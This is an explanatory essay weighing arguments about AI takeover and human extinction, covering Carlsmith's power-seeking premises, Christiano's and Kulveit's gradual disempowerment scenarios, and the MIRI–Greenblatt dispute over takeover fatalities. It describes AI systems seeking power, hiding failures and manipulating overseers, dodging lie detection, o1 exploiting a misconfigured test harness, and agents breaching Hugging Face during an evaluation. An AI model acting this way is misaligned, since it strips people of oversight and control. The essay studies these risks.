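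Participants rated the impact of an existential outcome, if it happened, about the same as that of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. A person who pictured the death of everyone on Earth would presumably have rated it far higher. Perhaps most answers were already near the top of the scale, or perhaps participants took "existential" simply to mean "very bad". We can't tell which from the ratings, but the second explanation would fit how loosely people use these words in public.

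In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi said the discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and Price also argues that responsible regulation has to address near and distant risks together. The experiments support this view as far as public concern goes, but they measured opinions immediately after people read five headlines. Much of the distraction complaint is about which bills lawmakers draft, what foundations fund and which stories editors run. A voter can worry about both kinds of risk more easily than a parliamentary committee can hold hearings on both at once. The experiments also predate September 2026, when extinction received heavy news coverage for weeks.

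Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages built on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and see no connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. They published in November 2025, ten months before Coxon's thread led members of Congress to call for a pause. It is too early to tell whether that mobilisation will last.

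## The view that a capability gap would cost humans their power, not necessarily their lives

Geoffrey Hinton has said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. His remark summarises an argument about power. If AI systems become much more capable than people, what happens to people will depend on what those systems are trying to achieve. People might die, live badly or live very well, but they would no longer decide which.

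### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, quotes him defining the problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside substantially more intelligent machines. In Campanella's (2024) retelling, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human line about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Gorillas had no say in this and can't reverse it.

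The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, worked the comparison up into a full argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of mental tasks as people can.) He called it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. It runs as follows:

1. Humans control the world more than any other species does, because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology.
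2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Those systems will act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals.
4. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
5. The systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo claimed only that there is a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. None of the five steps includes human death. What happens to people after step 5 depends on the goals in step 4, and a system with badly chosen goals might still have reasons to keep humans alive.

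In his conclusion, Ngo ranked his claims by how confident he was in each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident that people will build such systems, and next most confident that autonomous, misaligned ones would gain control. He was least confident that they would pursue large-scale goals, and he worried that he had relied too much on treating AI systems like people. Humans succeeded through intelligence combined with a relentless drive to survive and thrive. A highly intelligent system without that drive might never compete with people, so the argument depends on the systems' goals as well as the capability gap.

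Ngo borrowed a comparison from Russell to explain why the argument deserves attention despite these doubts. If a message from space announced that aliens would land on Earth within the next century, people could doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility and still agree that they ought to prepare. But Ngo warned against using the comparison to justify work on a risk far below 1%. If the probability were that low, he thought, the arguments probably contained some basic confusion that researchers should clear up first.

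### What the comparison with animals supports

Humans have driven some species to extinction without meaning to. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early 19th century, but hunters killed them for the market while farmers cleared their forests. The last one died in a zoo in 1914. Mountain gorillas also nearly went extinct, and about a thousand remain, largely because governments guard their forests and tourists pay to see them. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them. Rats do well in cities even though people have tried for centuries to get rid of them.

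A large gap in intelligence has therefore led to extinction, protection, farming and something close to a stalemate. The comparison somewhat supports the claim that the weaker side's welfare comes to depend on the stronger side's goals, but it provides very little evidence about which of these outcomes humans would face.

Even the claim about dependence has weaknesses. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense, and that a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but has no power over anyone. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are far more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate.

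Humans may owe their position less to individual brainpower than to culture, meaning their ability to communicate and store what they learn. Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This objection offers limited reassurance, because today's language models start with much of that culture, learned from an enormous store of human writing, and computers can pass information to one another far more easily than brains can.

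A more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people design AI systems, train them and decide what to connect them to. This is Carlsmith's main reason for calling the chimpanzee argument suggestive but far from airtight.

Other animals also offer more hopeful comparisons. Bostrom tells a fable about sparrows who want to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant, implying that this will go badly for them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* replies that species can relate in many other ways, including mutualism, in which each gives the other something of value. In parts of Africa, for example, birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests and eat the wax that the people leave behind. But mutualism depends on this exchange, and a sufficiently capable AI might need nothing that humans could provide.

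### Carlsmith's six premises

In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on AI risk, Carlsmith replaced the animal comparison with six explicit premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern what he called APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

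Because more power helps with almost any goal, an APS system might try to gain money, computers or influence even if nobody gave it power as a goal. Such a system would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021, if the earlier premises are true |
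|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
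| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Because each figure already assumes that the earlier premises are true, it is valid to multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith called this 5% subjective and highly unstable. When he used low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

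Carlsmith's fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. His fifth involves the permanent disempowerment of everyone, which would be far worse, and he thought it more likely than not that people would stop the process before then.

The fifth premise is about power rather than the number of deaths. Carlsmith includes mass destruction and even extinction among the ways AI systems could overcome human opposition, but he adds that a system could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. The sixth premise uses a definition of existential catastrophe, based on Ord's, that depends on how much of the future's value humanity has lost. If AI systems with bad goals permanently control the future, most of that value is gone even if billions of people are still alive. This makes the argument easier to defend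 than a prediction of extinction, because Carlsmith doesn't have to show that the systems would have both the means and a reason to kill everyone.

Carlsmith gives the last premise his highest probability but admits he hasn't thought about it very much. His main doubt is that the AI systems might create a good future anyway. Some people expect all highly intelligent beings to arrive at similar values because those values are objectively right. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing, since a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. Others argue that intelligent agents would have strategic reasons to cooperate. He finds this harder to assess but thinks humans would be unwise to depend on such reasons when the AI systems are much stronger. The systems might also be conscious and happy, or share some human values, which would make the loss smaller.

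Another difficulty is that a wonderful future might technically remain possible under AI rule, because the AI could choose it, even if it never would. Carlsmith compares this to his own freedom to jump out of a window, which he won't do. The same difficulty led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to define existential catastrophe by expected value, but Carlsmith leaves it unsolved.

He also denies that humans have a deep right to power over the systems they build. Sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral consideration and have just claims to political rights, and sharing power with them might eventually be right. He wants to avoid a transfer of power that AI systems force on people before people understand the choice. It is less clear how his view applies when people freely agree to every step but nobody chooses the overall result.

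### Losing power without a takeover

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes such a case. In its first scenario, machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, so over time they pursue those goals at the expense of goals that are harder to measure. For example, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and count which ones work, but trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano thought that a malicious system surprising its creators and quickly seizing power was probably not how things would go wrong.

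In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AI works well at first. Police forces using it bring down the number of reported crimes, and companies make higher profits. Eventually the systems start improving the numbers by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating customers. Investors still own their shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having the effect they wanted. Because people really are getting richer, thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it is.

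In Christiano's second scenario, training also produces some systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence, and after its release it would continue to be useful and look harmless. Its incentives would change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then start a cascade of failures. Christiano called this loss of control a "bang", but people might survive it, unlike one of Bostrom's bangs. He also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

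In 2020, Ngo gave little weight to arguments like Christiano's whimper, because hardly anyone had investigated in depth how such structural changes would cause lasting harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of the missing detail. In its scenario, humanity could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked and none deceived people or sought power.

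Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve people even as well as they do. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the researchers think it may matter even more that the institutions can't function without people.

People are both the economy's workers and its customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of others grow, ship and brew it for money, and because the buyer earns money in much the same way. If AI systems do the work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

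States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments had reason to build schools because they needed educated workers, and to extend political rights because they needed motivated soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Countries that live on income such as oil revenue, which political scientists call "rentier states", need their citizens less, and their governments tend to answer less to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a state that lives on taxes from AI profits, and an automated police force would remove the risk of refusal.

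Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. That limit would weaken if AI systems created ideas and passed them on to each other. A small early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

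Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this happening and tried to stop it, the usual remedies could move the problem somewhere else. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Competition also makes restraint harder, because a company or country that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that doesn't.

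The argument may underrate the other reasons institutions look after people. Governments already support children, pensioners and people too ill to work, and Norway is still a democracy despite its enormous oil revenues. These examples show that usefulness isn't the only thing protecting people, but they don't show that the protection would last if people were no longer useful. Pensioners vote and have relatives who work, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. No state has been able to do without people altogether, so there is no direct evidence either way.

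*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while many important jobs still needed people, workers would keep much of their bargaining power, though they might not know how close they were to losing it. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise in the early years of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task.

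### How gradual disempowerment could end in deaths

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do today while their share of the economy and their say in how it develops shrink towards nothing. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

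People's total income could rise while they become less able to buy necessities. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 2%. People's total income has doubled, but if AI businesses have also bid up the price of land, energy and food tenfold, people can buy only a fifth as many necessities as before. Entertainment might still be almost free, because AI can produce it so cheaply.

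As people's share of spending falls, companies have less reason to maintain the supply chains that keep people alive, and could stop making products that only humans need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar path, from widespread use of AI to job losses to people who cannot afford basic survival needs.

Owning shares or land might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Its members didn't starve, however, so the example illustrates a loss of power better than a loss of life. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered the possibility that humans would become too weak to defend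 their property rights.

The most pessimistic forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote is from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these. He put most of that probability on the process happening in the 2030s, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

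Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible, and their argument for it is the least developed part of their case. People who grow their own food can survive without an income, but not without land and water. For gradual disempowerment to leave no survivors, the machine economy would have to take or ruin nearly all habitable land, and everyone affected would have to fail to stop it. There is a separate dispute about whether AI systems in control would have any reason to go that far.

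### Whether intelligence leads to power

All these arguments rest on the assumption that more capable systems will end up with more power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more technology that people can use, so they consider it misleading to compare a future AI system with an unaided human.

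Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access its task requires. They think businesses will want these controls because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. The self-driving car industry offers some support for this view. Uber and Cruise gave up on robotaxis in the years after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

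Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the idea that intelligence is enough. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*),

where *c* stands for its mental capabilities, *a* for its autonomy, *r* for the resources it can use, *d* for the authority people have delegated to it, and *k* for its coordination and connections with other systems. The last symbol, *η*, stands for its surroundings, including the institutions and controls around it. Nobody can calculate anything with this formula, because *F* is unspecified. Its use is to show what a test of intelligence leaves out. Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend loans and then allows the same model to approve them and pay out the money. The model is no more intelligent than before, but *d* has increased, and so has the damage it could do.

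The formula is a problem for both sides of the debate. A system could be superhuman in every mental skill and still have little influence if people restrict what it can do and check its advice before acting on it. But a fairly limited system could become very influential if enough institutions relied on it. A system's formal authority can also be a misleading guide to its influence, because it may have technical access beyond its permissions, and a human reviewer who approves everything provides little protection.

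Carlsmith agrees that seeking power is very different from getting it. A system that outperforms the best individual humans might still lose to large organisations with good technology, including other AI systems that do what people want. To improve itself, it might need more computer chips, which are made in factories that cost billions of dollars. New technology often requires laboratories and experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. However skilled a system was at hacking, it would face the defences of its own time rather than today's.

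He answers the objection that human power comes from technology and organisation by arguing that AI systems could also use and invent technology, and could form their own organisations. Today's companies and governments are more capable than individuals, but they still depend on human abilities, and human values guide them to some extent. An organisation made up entirely of AI systems might not depend on human abilities or be guided by human values.

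Kulveit and colleagues reply differently. In their scenario, people increase *d* and *r* themselves, one decision at a time, because they benefit from it, so AI systems never have to seize anything. This exposes a gap in the argument that businesses will insist on control. Mistakes give a company a reason to supervise its AI, but if the system becomes reliable, supervision starts to look like a waste of money. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for systems that fail in ways their owners notice than for systems that serve their owners well while everyone else loses influence.

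In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The intrusion shows that AI agents can act together far outside the limits their developers intended, but not that they were seeking lasting power over people or could have kept it. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when people catch and correct a relatively weak system that seeks power in unintended ways. He would rather warning shots came early, while there is still time to learn from them, but he doubts they would be enough. A developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that get detected. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. Some developers might also carry on despite the warnings, for profit or because they think the risk is small.

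### What this view would protect first

On this view, the first thing to protect is people's practical ability to refuse, overrule and replace AI systems. Russell proposes building part of this protection into the systems by making them uncertain about what people want, so that they would be more willing to defer to people and accept correction. This could reduce the risk of a takeover, but it would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system obeyed its owner perfectly.

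For the gradual route, Kulveit and colleagues want governments to start by measuring how much influence people still have. They suggest recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict the assets that AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support human participation in important sectors. People might also have their own AI delegates to argue for their interests in negotiations that move too fast for humans.

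Kulveit and colleagues expect the restrictions to be mostly stopgaps. They cost money, so companies will look for ways around them. If only some countries adopt them, the countries whose people have the least power could end up with the strongest economies. The researchers concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

A guaranteed income would come second on this view, even though it might save more lives in the short run, because people who depend on a payment they cannot defend could lose it whenever the payer changes its mind. Defending it takes votes that still count, courts that people can understand, and enough people who know how to run essential services. Those skills may disappear early. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in human skills as soon as automation looks likely, before machines can do the job. A government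 that wanted to be able to switch off an AI system in twenty years would have to keep training people to do the system's work and paying them for skills the market no longer rewarded.

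## The view that an AI in control would kill everyone

If those protections fail and misaligned AI systems take over, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect no one to survive. They make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shares their view. MIRI's *The Problem*, which it published on its website in February 2025 and reposted on the forum LessWrong that August, gives "human extinction" as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods.

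Some people who also worry a great deal about an AI takeover disagree. Paul Christiano thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in 2025 that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Both accept that AI systems with all the power could kill everyone, but doubt that the systems would have a good enough reason to.

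### The case for extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI in control would kill people out of indifference, not hatred. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI compares this to builders giving no thought to the crabgrass on a construction site. Like Carlsmith, MIRI thinks resources and control help with almost any goal, so it expects a superintelligence to seek them.

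In *The Problem*, MIRI describes several ways an AI in control would kill people. It could put the matter and energy in air, water, food, sunlight and even human bodies to another use. People could also threaten it by building a second superintelligence with different goals, and an AI that could easily end that threat for good would probably do so. Even an AI that had nothing to fear from people could kill them through industrial growth. If its machines kept building more machines, their waste heat and pollution could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

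Soares answers objections to this view in *But why would the AI kill us?*, including that an AI could leave people alone and mine asteroids, since space contains far more energy and material than Earth. He replies that an indifferent AI can take both the asteroids and the living world, as long as it gets more energy out of living things than it spends collecting them. And if it surrounded the sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures practically all the sun's output, Earth would freeze even if no machine ever touched it. Soares also thinks that killing people would be easier than keeping watch over them while they tried to build a rival in secret.

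Another hope is that people would be worth keeping as trading partners. The economic law of comparative advantage shows that even a country that is worse at producing everything can trade profitably with a better one. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

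Both gain, but the calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist, so it doesn't show that Freedonia earns more by trading with Sylvania than by taking its land. When cars replaced horses, many owners sent their horses to be made into glue rather than keep paying for hay. Most horses alive today are kept because people like them. Soares accepts that, likewise, an AI that enjoyed having people around wouldn't kill them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

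An AI that was indifferent to people would also do little harm if its ambitions were modest. Yudkowsky replies that if a company built an AI that retired to the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that training on hard problems rewards persistence. His evidence is a 2024 hacking exercise in which the program that OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. But o1 was persisting at a task people had set, which is quite different from wanting all of the sun's energy. Greenblatt gives a better reason to expect expansion. If there are several AI systems, only one has to want to expand, unless the systems agree to hold back or the others fight to prevent it.

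All of this supports the conditional claim that people die if an AI has all the power and is completely indifferent to them. Soares told his critics that he was arguing only for this in his essay, and that whether an AI would be completely indifferent was a separate question.

### What it would cost to leave people alive

Christiano took up that separate question in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, and began by asking for numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its total resources by killing humanity. Most of this gain would come from avoiding a delay, because an AI that kept Earth habitable would have to build up its industry more slowly. Christiano thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out a month later can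 reach very slightly fewer of them.

Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimated the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and the resources given up at well under a billionth of what the AI would eventually control.

Keeping people alive would take so few of an AI's resources that even a tiny weight on their survival in its goals would be reason enough to do it. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

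Christiano made a similar argument about humans as rivals, saying that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from them below one in a billion. Another commenter added that giving every person several superintelligent guards would not take much more than keeping that person fed. If so, Soares is wrong that surveillance would be much harder than killing, at least for an AI that is already in control. Christiano thinks a weaker AI, still unsure of its position, might well kill a great many people.

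Yudkowsky's answer is that cheapness is not a motive. Seen from the sun, Earth covers a very small share of the sky,

*R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where *R* is Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and *d* its distance from the sun (150 billion metres). Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight would cost an AI that share of its energy. The same share of $170 billion, the fortune Yudkowsky attributes to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to any stranger who asks, but he has no reason to.

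Yudkowsky later explained that he meant only the narrow point that an AI would not keep people alive just because doing so took few resources. An AI that did want people alive would not need a large solar system to sustain them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Christiano does not dispute this point, because he never claimed otherwise. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have the tiny amount of concern for people that would lead it to spare them.

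### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Christiano's main evidence is human behaviour. People are the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has observed, and he thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Human values are also a mix of many preferences. If AI systems have similarly mixed values, some of their preferences could easily be about the people who built them, especially as developers train these systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind. Christiano could imagine someone reducing the chance that AI systems would care slightly about people to 50%, but not to 10%.

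Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, because the concern has to last as the system becomes more capable and reconsiders its goals. MIRI compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people didn't end up wanting descendants above everything else. They also wanted sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. An AI rewarded for kindness might likewise learn something that looks like kindness only under the conditions of its training. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that many details of human niceness are accidental, and that a very different mind would fill them in differently and probably arrive at something people wouldn't recognise as nice.

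Both sides are generalising from one species, which is very little evidence. The human example doesn't clearly favour MIRI, because the evolution that gave people a taste for junk food also produced people who run donkey sanctuaries. But Christiano concedes an important difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smart. If kindness regularly lowered the AI's reward, training would eventually remove it.

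Greenblatt adds a second possible reason for an AI to spare people, which is that others might reward it for doing so. Even an AI that cared nothing for people might keep them alive if someone else valued them, such as aliens it expected to meet later. Some philosophers and AI researchers also take seriously the idea of *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each keep their side of a bargain because each can work out how the other reasons. In Christiano's version, a civilisation that kept control of its AI simulates other AIs that wrongly believe they have taken control, and rewards the ones that treat their humans well. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a small reason to treat people well.

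Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what most people are hoping for when they ask why an AI would kill them. It is also unclear what the aliens would pay for. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that some might prefer humans stored as a curiosity to humans living freely.

Even an AI that cares about people might kill them, depending on the form its concern takes. One of Greenblatt's critics described an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. To this AI, eight billion people are worth eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to save them. But suppose that sparing them causes a delay that puts a single galaxy out of reach. A galaxy of 100 billion stars is worth 100 trillion points, or 12,500 times as much as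 everyone on Earth, so the AI would kill everyone to avoid the delay.

When another commenter raised this problem, Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large they turned out to be. People do have such values, and he thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who try to do the most good overall, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critics doubt that a superintelligence would share this trait, and one called the idea "absolutely bonkers". Greenblatt's definition resolves the objection to his arithmetic, but it also narrows what counts as slight concern, so a high probability of such concern is harder to justify.

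### What kind of survival slight concern would buy

An AI could keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt imagines it boiling the oceans while people live in shelters, or scanning people's brains and running them as software, which is called *uploading*. He estimates that uploading might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. Preserving the Earth as well would take more than sheltering people, but he thinks it would still take less than a billionth.

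Soares doubts that an AI with a little concern for "something kinda like humans" would keep the humans it already had. He compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals. Given enough power, those people might redesign the animals completely. An AI might similarly replace humans with an improved imitation, which Soares counts as killing them.

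Soares also sees trouble with an AI that tries to give people what they want. It would have to decide whether to let a baby grow up, though the baby has never asked to. If it grants adults their wishes, many could agree to each step and still ruin themselves, ending up in a state that would have horrified them at the start. Christiano thinks Soares makes kindness sound much harder than it is. Someone who tries to help a weaker creature, and finds that it dreads the help as much as death, will normally try something else, and doesn't need a perfect theory of the creature's well-being to do so. That seems right for sudden and obvious harms, but it is less convincing for Soares's chain of wishes, because nobody objects at any step.

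The exchange led Soares to give a little more weight to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep the people who already exist and warp them in a direction it preferred. He had already told Christiano that he didn't rule out a small future for humanity on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer". So part of the disagreement is about words, since Soares counts as death some outcomes that others count as survival. Many people outside this debate might agree with him. One commenter suspected that plenty of religious people would rather die an ordinary death than be uploaded and kept in an alien zoo.

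### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he defines his terms carefully. He excludes takeovers in which AI systems gain power through deals with people and mostly honour those deals. *Extinction* means that every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. *Death* includes being altered without informed consent, if the person would consider the change about as bad as dying or if it turns them into someone radically different. Uploading counts as death only if the person would still object to it after thinking it over. Greenblatt doesn't call it extinction if humans make an informed choice to die out or become something else.

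These definitions differ from the strict, biological meaning of human extinction. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, Greenblatt would call humanity extinct even though billions of human bodies were still alive. He would also count people as survivors if everyone willingly became software, which would end the biological species. He doubts that counting these uploads as survivors changes his numbers much.

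He starts with the danger that industrial expansion kills people as a by-product. He gives an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, from their own values or from trade. That motivation could still fail. The systems might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a lot to them, or they might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause. They might also just never get round to it, as human organisations rarely do a good job on very cheap, very minor priorities. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a failure at 20%, so the chance that slight motivation is present and sufficient is

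0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%. He also sees a 30% chance that the systems care a good deal more than slightly, and this reduces the 20% to 15%. Some systems may not want to expand quickly at all. After these adjustments, he is left with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An AI in control might also kill people deliberately. People feature heavily in the data it learns from, so it might develop strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, and adds an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

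People could also die in the takeover itself, because killing them might help an AI gain or keep power and because failed attempts could be deadly. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He based this partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small share of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders want a country to rule and trade with, while an AI needs neither. Greenblatt answered that mass killing could provoke stronger resistance, and that a patient AI could do better by building up power gradually. He thinks weak AI systems are more dangerous during a takeover than strong ones, because they would find it harder to secure their position without killing.

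Adding the three chances of extinction gives

15% + 4% + 5% = 24%,

or about 25%. (Strictly, the 5% applies only to the futures in which expansion leaves someone alive, but correcting for this changes the total by less than one percentage point.) In the remaining 75% of futures, Greenblatt expects all the causes together to kill about 35% of people. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

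0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

which he gives as about 50%. This is an average over many possible futures, and half of humanity dying need not be a likely result in any of them.

### Which number matters most

The chance of extinction depends mainly on the 85%, the chance of at least slight motivation. Greenblatt says that if AI systems had all the power and no motivation to keep people alive, everyone would die. The 15% chance that they have no motivation therefore roughly accounts for his 15% chance of extinction through expansion. If *m* is the chance of slight motivation, and the other two routes have separate 4% and 5% chances of killing everyone who is left, then the total chance of extinction is about

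1 − *m* × 0.96 × 0.95.

With *m* at 85% this gives 22%, close to Greenblatt's rounded figure.

Greenblatt's later estimates, given in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, suggest a figure below the 85%. He put the chance that AI systems would care enough for reasons of their own at 35%. He gave 75% for trade providing a sufficient incentive, as long as the systems take acausal trade seriously and nobody offers them more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%, but Greenblatt agrees that they are correlated, so the true figure should be lower. He also guessed that about 60% of his case for slight motivation came from trade, which would be with beings that nobody has ever detected.

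The critic who imagined the AI that scores stars and lives put the chance that an AI would have any motive to spare people, including trade, at no more than 10–15%. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the result of the simplified calculation.

| What changes | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*m* = 85%) | 22% | 50% |
| *m* = 35% (concern without any trade) | 68% | 79% |
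| *m* = 12.5% (the middle of the critic's range) | 89% | 93% |
| Deliberate extinction doubles to 8% | 26% | 52% |
| Extinction during the takeover doubles to 10% | 27% | 52% |
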